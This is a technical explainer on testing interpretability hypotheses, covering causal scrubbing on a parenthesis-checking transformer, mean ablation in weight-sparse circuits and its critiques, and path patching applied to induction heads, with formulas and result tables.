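where J(a; z | b) is the information that a and z share beyond what b already provides. The constraint fixes H(a) and H(b), and H(b, z) is already as large as possible from the previous step. J cannot be negative, so the total is largest when J is zero. The algorithm achieves this, because it chooses a by looking only at b. Repeating the step until it reaches the inputs gives the theorem. For a finite set of inputs, only one distribution has the maximum entropy.

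The total entropy equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each of its nodes discards. If A′ and B′ are independent and each is true half the time, together they carry 2 bits. D′ computes "A′ or B′", which carries 0.81 bits, so it discards 1.19 bits. A hypothesis whose nodes discard more information allows more randomization, so the network has more opportunities to fail the test.

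But the most random replacement may not be the most damaging. A false hypothesis can pass partly because the algorithm does not search for the permitted replacements that would most reduce the network's performance.

### Three claims about a parenthesis checker

The parenthesis checker is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads strings of up to 40 parentheses, placed between a start token and an end token. Its attention runs in both directions, and it gives its answer at the start token. On randomly generated strings, it has an accuracy of 99.99% and an average loss of 0.0003.

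A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that no final portion of the string contains more opening than closing parentheses. For example, ")(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test because it ends with an opening parenthesis. The string "()))" passes the horizon test but fails the count test.

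Earlier, unpublished work on the model had suggested that it carries out both tests using pᵢ, the proportion of opening parentheses from position i to the end of the string. The string passes the count test if p₁ is exactly 0.5, and the horizon test if every pᵢ is at most 0.5. Redwood Research turned this explanation into three claims. In head names, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

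1. Three heads send the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both signal whether the string passes the count test and starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 signals whether it passes the horizon test.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on what they read at the first parenthesis. This comes from head 0.0, which writes p₁ there along a fixed direction, and from the token embedding, which shows whether the parenthesis is opening.
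3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and what matters at each one is whether the horizon test fails there.

The check on the first parenthesis is logically unnecessary. If a string starts with a closing parenthesis and has equal counts, the rest contains more opening parentheses than closing ones, so the string fails the horizon test anyway. The hypothesis includes the check because the model appears to perform it, and the interpretation graph has to describe the model's procedure.

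To test the first claim, the researchers reduced the model to five computations: the three heads, everything else that feeds into the final sum, and the output. The node for each head includes all the earlier computation it depends on. If the reference string is balanced, heads 1.0 and 2.0 can each take their activation from any string that starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal counts, such as "())(()". Head 2.1 can take its activation from any string that passes the horizon test, such as "()))". The other terms in the sum can come from any string. None of these strings has to be balanced, but the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer "balanced" when it runs on the combined activations.

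### The scores

Redwood Research reports the result as a share of loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%.

L_model is the intact model's average loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss under causal scrubbing. L_shuffled is its loss when its outputs are randomly paired with the wrong inputs. Scrubbing does the same thing under the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. The share can be negative or exceed 100%. Redwood Research treats it as an aid for comparing losses and says it means little as a fraction.

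| Claims tested | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific because each added claim permits more replacements. Claim 1 allows the test to replace the whole output of head 2.0 with an activation that the model produces on some string. With claim 2, the test assembles the input to head 2.0 from several strings, and the head computes on the combination. Under the full hypothesis, the test mixes up to 51 inputs in one run: four for head 1.0, four for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one for each position) and one for the remaining terms. Small errors from the early replacements pass through the later layers and add to the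 errors there. Claim 2 alone adds 0.23 to the loss from claim 1, and claim 3 alone adds 0.38. Together they add 0.92, more than the sum of the two, so the errors also make each other worse.

Claim 3 is especially hard to satisfy. Head 2.1 detects any sign of imbalance, so when the reference string is balanced, all of the head's separately drawn inputs must be free of such signs. If each of 40 inputs had a 2% chance of carrying one by accident, 55% of runs would contain at least one. With the first version of the claim, the average loss on balanced strings was 3.61, and the share recovered was 77%. The researchers had assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current and later positions, but it also attends slightly to earlier ones. After they adjusted the proportions to include this, the share rose to 84%. The adjusted tests still classify every string correctly.

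Adding detail to a hypothesis can raise its score. The first version rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split the input to head 2.1 at each position into terms and drew each term separately. Drawing the terms from different strings diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The researchers did not count this as an improvement, because the more detailed hypothesis also permits drawing the terms together, which gives 77% again.

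The 72% is measured against shuffling, which is a very low baseline because the model is confident and its shuffled answers are often confidently wrong. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on this scale. The complete hypothesis therefore does worse than a constant guess. The researchers acknowledged this after publication but still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model stays confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they expected that recalibrating its probabilities would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The scrubbed model's accuracy gives this view some support, since it is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time.

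The scores are also weaker evidence for individual claims than they seem. To check whether head 0.0 mattered in claim 2, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a random string. The share recovered fell only from 88% to 84%. They considered the drop significant, but most of the 88% evidently does not depend on identifying head 0.0's role correctly.

There was also evidence that the hypothesis is missing a path. Head 1.1 seems to detect some failures of the horizon test and pass this information to the first parenthesis, where head 2.0 reads it, but claim 2 treats this path as unimportant. The path is consistent with the earlier observation that head 2.0 pushes about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test towards "unbalanced", although under the hypothesis it should not be able to recognize them.

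One of the method's inventors later wrote, in a comment on Redwood Research's post, that few people had built on causal scrubbing, partly because it makes explanations look bad. The inventor thought the explanations really were unimpressive, and said the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, and that an explanation of how one such model does modular arithmetic had held up under a similar test.

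### Rewriting the graph

Claim 2 says that head 0.0 writes the proportion along a fixed direction. The map c only matches whole nodes, so it cannot express this as it stands. But G can be any graph that computes the same function as the network, which allows researchers to split the head's output into two nodes. If a is the output and φ(p₁) is a formula's prediction of it from the proportion, then

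a = φ(p₁) + (a − φ(p₁)).

The first term is the prediction and the second is the residual, which is the prediction's error. Under the hypothesis, only the prediction matters, so the test replaces the residual with one from a random string. If the formula is poor, the residual contains information that later heads use, so replacing it raises the loss.

The researchers derived the formula from the head's weights and attention. At the first parenthesis, head 0.0 attends about equally to every parenthesis in the string. Each opening parenthesis contributes a vector v, and each closing one contributes a vector w that points in nearly the opposite direction. The output is therefore close to p₁v + (1 − p₁)w, which moves along a straight line as p₁ changes. The share recovered was 88% both before and after the split, so replacing the residual did not visibly lower it. This supports the claim about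 the direction, but it is not new evidence that the head computes p₁, because an error in that claim would already have lowered the share before the split.

Splitting an activation by subspace, as described earlier, is another such rewrite. Redwood Research also lists two for components that do not correspond to features one to one:

- If different paths use a component's output in different ways, duplicate the component in G, so that each copy can have its own role.
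- If several components compute one feature, either give I a copy of the feature for each component, which samples them separately, or merge them in G, which samples them together.
Splitting a node's output can also handle a neuron that represents two variables at once. Suppose it computes (cx₁ + dx₂)², which equals c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂. The first two terms each depend on one variable, and the third is interference between them. The hypothesis can assign roles to the first two terms and treat the third as noise, to be resampled. The noise then affects different inputs from the ones it originally affected, but its average cost stays about the same. If the rest of the network had been correcting for the interference, resampling would disrupt the correction and the loss would change.

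This freedom allows graphs that compute the right function without explaining anything. A table that lists the result for every input is a valid choice of G. If the model's loss is always zero, the constant zero is valid too. Causal scrubbing can't reject such a graph for being uninformative, because it only tests whether an interpretation fits the chosen graph. Researchers are responsible for choosing a graph that still resembles the network's own computation. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls the use of rewrites one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

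### What counts as the same value

The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a feature. This works for yes-or-no features but causes problems for continuous ones. If part of the network represents a quantity, its activation at 0.50 should be nearly interchangeable with its activation at 0.51, but the algorithm never swaps them. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, because the method requires perfect agreement between inputs while researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. Redwood has experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps, but it is not yet clear how that version should combine two hypotheses into one.

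Exact agreement also requires a dataset with enough matching inputs. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular last name at three others. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such sequence. If only the reference input matches, the algorithm draws it again and replaces nothing. A more detailed feature can therefore score better simply because the test makes fewer swaps, and an interpretation graph that copies the whole input at every node passes automatically when no input occurs twice. Researchers could avoid this shortage by generating matching inputs instead of searching the dataset for them, when they know how to do so.

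Finally, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always coincide in the dataset, because they permit the same swaps. If they coincide most of the time, confusing them has little effect on the result. For example, in the first version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 signalled only whether the counts were equal. For a balanced reference string, the test could therefore use activations from strings such as ")(()", which these heads treat as unbalanced. The share recovered was still 88%, the same as for the later combination of claims 1 and 2. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised it to 93% and cut the average loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers knew to look for this check from their earlier work on the model and noted that the 88% alone would not have shown that anything was missing.

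## The string-closing circuit: what to put in place of removed activations

An attention head is a large unit, and researchers who build a circuit out of heads have to work out afterwards what each one does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe transformers that OpenAI trained to have small circuits, readable at the level of single neurons. To test each circuit, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their means, one of the substitutes that Redwood Research had argued against.

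### Training a model with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the training program keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary (dense) models of similar ability.

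A node in this graph is a single number at each token position. It can be a neuron's output, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or one coordinate of what a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one residual coordinate and writes to one makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. As with heads, keeping two nodes also keeps the connection between them, but here that connection is a single weight.

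The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right token. An even guess between two tokens would have a loss of 0.69. The search, called pruning, has three steps:

1. Give every node a score between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive scores keep their own activations. Freeze every other node at its mean over the pretraining data, at all token positions and on all prompts.
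2. Adjust all the scores together by gradient descent, to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
3. Vary the number of nodes kept until the loss reaches 0.15.

They also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, because pruning often leaves it badly miscalibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, and they removed some leftover nodes by hand from the circuits they interpreted.

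### Twelve nodes and nine edges

In the string-closing task, the code contains a string that opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the same kind of quote mark. The circuit does this in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP respond to the opening token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Next, a head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Write q for the query at the last token, and kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value at position i. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, the head computes

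aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

The query is roughly the same positive number every time, and the key is high at the opening quote, so the head mostly attends there. Its output has the same sign as the classifier at that position. A positive output favours the double closing quote, and a negative one favours the single closing quote.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components (the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value) have 41 edges in the full model, so the circuit uses about a fifth of them. The researchers hope that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. They also tested one simplification on the whole pretraining distribution. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The query is therefore close to constant,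 though its variation still helps prediction on some inputs.

The explanation of a circuit for nested lists is supported by predictions about how the full network behaves on new inputs, which don't depend on any choice of ablation. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head makes the model close two brackets if the average is high enough. If that is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The model does make this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment makes it close two brackets when it should close one. However, the researchers chose which circuits to interpret based on their apparent simplicity, and this one needed some manual rescaling.

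### Smaller circuits, and what deletion shows

At the same target loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models because nearly every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, in two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, two of them had smaller circuits, by a narrower margin.

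In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues froze the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the tasks collapsed. The rest of the model evidently can't compensate for the loss, whereas in GPT-2 small, backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed. But a circuit can be necessary for a task and still lack parts that the model normally uses.

### The case against zero and mean ablation

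When Redwood Research claims that a part of a network doesn't matter, it means that the behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the part's activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. The stronger claim that the network never uses the part's output would be false for almost any model, because replacing that output with enormous numbers would wreck the model. Resampling tests the weaker claim, because it keeps the distribution but breaks the link to the input. Redwood Research gives three arguments against the alternatives to resampling.

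A component may never produce its mean activation. If its activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre. Later components never received such a value in training, so their response to it reveals little about how the network normally works.

The effect on the score can also be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting some irrelevant part to its mean happens to raise the prediction. This ablation improves performance on data where the model's predictions are usually too low, but it worsens performance where they are usually too high, making the part look important.

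Finally, a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood's example is a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, M3 takes its place. For instance, suppose M1 outputs a and M2 outputs b, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is ab. M3 outputs b when M2's output is 0, and otherwise outputs 0. The network computes M1 × (M2 + M3).

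| Treatment of M2 | M2 | M3 | Network's output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | b | 0 | ab | 100% |
| Zero or mean ablation | 0 | b | ab | 100% |
| Resampling ablation | b′, from another input | 0 | ab′ | 50% |

M2 appears to do nothing under zero or mean ablation, although the intact network relies on it for every answer. Resampling reveals M2's role because M3 stays off while M2 sends the wrong value. Redwood concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

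### The defence of mean ablation

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues accept much of this. They turn causal scrubbing's two kinds of replacement into two conditions, one for values that an explanation treats as the same (interchangeability) and one for irrelevant nodes. They say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

The circuits meet the interchangeability condition on only some tasks, according to an experiment that forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, low or high. If each node only signals whether a feature is present, the circuit should still work. Many circuits did, but some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for no list, a flat list and a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so that the head attends more to recent tokens. An interpretation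 graph could give the three-level node three values, but the growing keys are a harder case because causal scrubbing handles continuous features badly.

Sparsity also had a drawback in this experiment. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits larger, but it generally made its nodes easier to reduce to two values.

For irrelevant nodes, the researchers replaced the condition with mean ablation after finding in early experiments that resampling was much harder to satisfy, even without the interchangeability condition. Neither test implies the other, although the researchers describe mean ablation as strictly weaker. In the earlier example, a network that works only if an activation stays on the circle would pass under resampling and fail under mean ablation.

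They think the loss in rigour is modest, and they respond to each of Redwood's arguments. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and that even then these values should hurt performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects, in their view, probably add noise and make circuits look worse on average. They cite the reverse test in response to the worry about lost variation, and say it reduces the risk without eliminating it.

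The three-module network shows how the risk can remain, because the false claim that the circuit consists of M1 and M3 passes both tests. With M2 frozen at its mean of 0, this circuit is right every time. In the reverse test, M1 and M3 are frozen at their means, which are also 0, and the network outputs 0 on every input.

The appendix makes a stronger case against another method, activation patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact. The test therefore misses the part of the circuit that carries the name to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation removes the name, so pruning has to keep that part. This objection is to closely matched pairs, though, since resampling from random pretraining text would usually remove the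 name too.

It matters which data the mean is taken over, as it did for the indirect object circuit, because an average over string-closing prompts could still indicate that a string is open. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay on the same line of research, describes averaging over all the pretraining data as a slightly stronger test, but weaker than full causal scrubbing.

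### When the search exploits the ablation

The claim that unnatural values usually do harm is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance. But pruning tries a vast number of combinations and keeps those that lower the loss, so it can select the rare ones that help.

Drori found signs of this in a task where the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and similar prompts about men with "he". When Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ("when" for women and "is" for men), pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task at a similar loss. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the choice of which nodes to freeze must have created much of the behaviour.

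Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One head that attends strongly to the name in the original model attends equally to every token in the pruned model. The circuit works only because the values it kept are close to zero except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the last token did not depend on that name.

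The most direct test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Drori pruned the same model 100 times, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they reversed the gender of the second name, which the full model doesn't do.

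Normalisation is part of the explanation. With most nodes frozen, the residual stream is smaller, so the last normalisation step magnifies whatever remains, and a weak signal can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to the new prompts in one of two models and worse in the other.

Because these experiments used zero ablation, they don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. Drori had adopted zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would add about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Still, pruning can exploit any fixed substitute, including a mean. One commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to freeze and which to leave running, to raise the loss as much as possible. A circuit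 that needs one particular combination of frozen nodes would then fail. The false circuit in the three-module network would still pass, because that network gives the right answers whether M2 is frozen or running.

### Whether stricter tests are worth having

Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, the inventor of the method who wrote the critical retrospective described earlier, still considers its measure by far the most reasonable one, and he values that it gives the whole explanation a single score. But he writes that the method is tedious to implement, that it gave mediocre results on the indirect object circuit, and that Redwood persuaded few people that a poor score reveals an important flaw. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and he would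 rather judge work on model internals by how well it performs on practical tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt tried to explain how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", and found many small heuristics with no simple summary. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that researchers tend to pick behaviours that are easy to explain, and then mistake one mechanism for the whole. Closing a string is one of these easy behaviours, so the circuit's small size is weak evidence about how much of a model's ordinary predictions anyone could explain this way.

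The researcher who had replied to Shlegeris with the example of modular arithmetic agreed that poor scores had discouraged people from using causal scrubbing. But he or she added that two other researchers had successfully used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of public challenges, in which contestants had to work out what a small network computes. Shlegeris accepted these examples, which do not contradict his main claim about larger models.

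## Induction heads: a hypothesis written as a set of paths

Four of the heads in the indirect object circuit are induction heads, which also occur in much smaller models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define them as heads that make B more likely as the next token when given "A B … A". For example, GPT-2 follows a lone "N" with common endings such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify the heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

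The standard explanation involves two heads. Let j be the position of B and i the position of the second A.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous token head attends from j to j − 1 and records at j that A came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the A at position i. The key at j contains the record of A, so the two match and the head attends to j.
3. The head's value comes from the token at j, which is B, and its output raises the score of B.

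In *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, Rousell showed that this algorithm works by writing it in a small programming language and compiling it into transformer weights. After "A B A", the resulting model gives B a score of 1.04 and other tokens scores close to zero. But heads in a trained model may do something more complicated.

The explanation mostly specifies the routes by which the induction head's query, key and value each get their information. A set of paths can record these routes even when two of them share an edge.

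### From one connection to any set of paths

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the direct effect of one head, the sender, on one or more receivers, such as the queries of later heads. They first run the model on an original prompt and on a new one. They then run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original output, and save the values that reach the receivers. Finally, they run the original prompt with these saved values at the receivers and measure how much the logit difference changes. Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through one of them, but the MLPs are recomputed, so a route from the sender through an MLP to a receiver still counts as direct.

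Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended this to hypotheses about any number of complete paths from input to output. Wang and colleagues' version changes the connection of interest and looks for an effect. Their more general version instead changes everything that should not matter under the hypothesis and checks that the output stays the same.

A hypothesis in this form is a tuple (G, δ, P, D):

- G is a computational graph of the network.
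- δ measures how much two outputs differ. It can be the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two sets of predictions.
- P is the set of important paths.
- D is a joint distribution over pairs (x_r, x_c) of a reference input and a counterfactual input.

If G has N paths, its unrolled version G_T has N copies of the input. The test computes

G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x₁, …, x_N), where xᵢ = x_r if path i is in P, and xᵢ = x_c otherwise.

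In the theory of causal inference, this quantity is a deterministic version of a path-specific effect.

All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. One reason, given earlier for causal scrubbing, is that the result should not depend on how finely someone divides the unimportant part. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also argue that sharing an input helps keep activations realistic when nodes are redundant. Suppose three nodes compute the same function f, and a later node averages their outputs. With one counterfactual input x_c, the average is f(x_c), which the network produces in normal use. If each node received a different input, the average would be a mixture that the later layers may never have received. Sharing also takes less compute, because the program can compute each repeated term once and store it.

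Importance is therefore a property of the set as a whole. A hypothesis can leave out two paths that cancel, like the opposite heads described earlier, even though it could not leave out either one alone.

### Measuring what the paths leave unexplained

A strict version of the hypothesis would require G_H(x_r, x_c) to equal G(x_r) for every pair in D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for real networks, which would pass only on a very narrow dataset or with nearly everything marked as important. They use averages instead:

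- Average unexplained effect: AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]
- Average total effect: ATE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]
- Proportion explained: (1 − AUE(H) / ATE(H)) × 100%

The total effect is the unexplained effect there would be if no path were important. The two-layer network from the first section, with f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², illustrates these quantities. Let D contain two equally likely pairs, (1, 3) and (3, 1), and let δ be the absolute difference. The intact network outputs 12 on input 1 and 90 on input 3, so the average total effect is 78.

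| Paths claimed to be unimportant | Output, reference 1 | Output, reference 3 | AUE | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| X → A → Y | 14 | 88 | 2 | 97% |
| X → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y | 52 | 34 | 48 | 38% |
| Both paths through f₁ | 84 | 18 | 72 | 8% |
| All four | 90 | 12 | 78 | 0% |

The proportion is negative if the patched network does worse than one that runs entirely on the counterfactual input. It can also be misleadingly high if δ compares losses and the network is usually right and confident. Running such a network on the counterfactual input produces a very large loss, so even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly everything. The parenthesis checker had a similar problem with its shuffled baseline.

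Because the measure is an average, it can hide large errors on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum error instead when rare failures matter. A low average error also shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. For instance, if a network's answer is a majority vote among several of its parts, a hypothesis that includes any majority of them would score perfectly.

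### The counterfactual input is part of the claim

The distribution D determines which information the unimportant paths lose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often somewhat larger than N. The researchers wanted to know which heads use N.

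One experiment used a counterfactual prompt with a different number. Another added random noise to the input, as in an older method called causal tracing. The intact model predicts a number as the next token with a probability of 88.1%. This fell to 82.5% when head 5.6 received the noisy input and to 83.9% when head 6.1 did. With a different number as the counterfactual, it was 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. These heads probably signal that the token before the hyphen is a number, mostly regardless of which number it is, so changing the number preserves the signal that noise destroys.

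Feeding all the heads the noisy input reduced the probability of a number to 26.9%, while feeding them all a different number left it at 88.1%. Path patching found fewer heads than adding noise did. Two experiments on the same model and prompts can identify different heads because they test different claims. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the narrower result but concede that, without knowing the true mechanism, they can't say which result represents it better.

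They also tried building hypotheses for these prompts automatically, by adding heads in order of their individual effects. Keeping two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, explained 72.8%, and keeping eight of the 144 heads explained 98.0%. All the MLPs kept running on the reference prompt, as in the indirect object study.

### Fifteen paths, then more

The model for the induction study has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the heads' attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training. The graph includes the loss on each token, and δ is the absolute change in that loss. Paths that only move probability from one wrong token to another therefore count as unimportant.

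The experiment tests only paths through the two induction heads, and all other paths keep the reference input in every test. The researchers also changed the baseline so that 0% represents the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter at all. Running both heads on another, randomly chosen text changes the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

The first hypothesis is the standard explanation, written as three sets of paths:

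- The value at j depends only on the token at j, which reaches the induction head directly, without passing through any layer 0 head.
- The query at i depends only on the token at i, also directly.
- The key at j depends only on what head 0.0 writes there, which can come from any token up to and including j.

In an example prompt with a repeated song lyric, the hypothesis consists of 15 paths: one for the value, one for the query and 13 for the key. Together they explain 28.2% of the effect. When the researchers tested each claim separately, the query claim explained 48.7%, the key claim 53.3% and the value claim, which seems the safest, only 64.1%.

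| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained | Loss difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads unimportant | – | 0% | 0.70 |
| Initial | The standard explanation | 28.2% | 0.50 |
| Positional | All layer 0 heads can carry the relevant token | 48.6% | 0.36 |
| Long | Queries and keys depend on three tokens | 55.2% | 0.31 |
| Final | Head 1.5's key can also use the token at j | 73.5% | 0.19 |

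The researchers first refined the hypothesis after noticing that several layer 0 heads attend substantially to their own position. Such a head writes a linear transformation of the normalised token there, which an induction head can learn to read along with the original. They therefore added eight paths for the query, from the token at i through each layer 0 head, and eight similar paths for the value. To test the query paths together, they computed the query on a text that took the token at i from the reference and all the others from the counterfactual. The query score rose from 48.7% to 72.6%, and the value score from 64.1% to 86.2%.

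For the key, they let all eight heads carry the token at j − 1 but excluded tokens before it. This raised the score only slightly, to 55.8%, which suggested that the excluded tokens mattered. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent ones. The model may therefore match longer sequences, comparing both A₁ and A₂ in "A₁ A₂ B … A₁ A₂" before predicting B. The second refinement lets the key depend on the three tokens before j, and the query on the token at i and the two before it. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well. The score for queries and keys together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%.

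### One head with two jobs

The hypothesis now included every path that seemed relevant to induction, but nearly half the effect was still missing. To locate the missing part, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took individual texts, patched in many counterfactual inputs for each, and recorded the average change in loss at each token. They kept the sign of the change to see where the patched model did better or worse. They call this method path patching attribution.

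In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, patching head 1.5 tended to raise the loss on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" if they had appeared before. The researchers proposed that the head also "parrots", meaning that it raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever the current token is. It could do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often they repeated in the training data. Similarly, the head repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" in different contexts.

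Head 1.5 can parrot a token only if its key depends on that token, but in the long hypothesis the key at position j depends only on the tokens before j. The final refinement adds the paths from the token at j to the head's key, both directly and through the layer 0 heads, and the proportion explained rises by 18.3 points.

On the subset of the data where induction usually helps, the long hypothesis explains about 76% of the effect, leaving 0.219 out of 0.907 unexplained. On tokens that have occurred earlier in the text and are not among the 200 most common, it explains only about 46%, leaving 0.777 out of 1.444 unexplained. These figures are not on the same scale as the table above, because the baseline for the full dataset is 0.432 in this comparison instead of 0.702, perhaps because the comparison concerns head 1.5 alone.

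The evidence for the added paths is stronger than the evidence for parroting. The 18.3 points show that head 1.5's key depends on the token at j, but a head that used this token for some other purpose might give the same result. The evidence for parroting comes from the attention patterns and the subset comparison. This evidence also shows that a head can pass the random-token test for induction heads and still do something else on ordinary text.

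Adding paths usually makes a hypothesis easier to satisfy, and a hypothesis that marks every path as important scores 100% by definition, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the hypothesis with the lower unexplained effect when two have the same number of paths. Their four hypotheses differ in size, so the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% has to be judged alongside the number of paths added. Even the largest hypothesis leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained, and the heads may have other, unidentified functions.

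### The same heads under causal scrubbing

An earlier study from the same organisation, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the standard explanation with a finer graph that separates each layer 0 head's attention pattern from the information the head carries, so that the two can come from different texts. Each reference text has the same counterfactual partner in every experiment. Running the induction heads on the partner text raises the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the study reports how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovers.

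| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All layer 0 heads contribute, with attention patterns from the partner text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four layer 0 heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads have an idealised role in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

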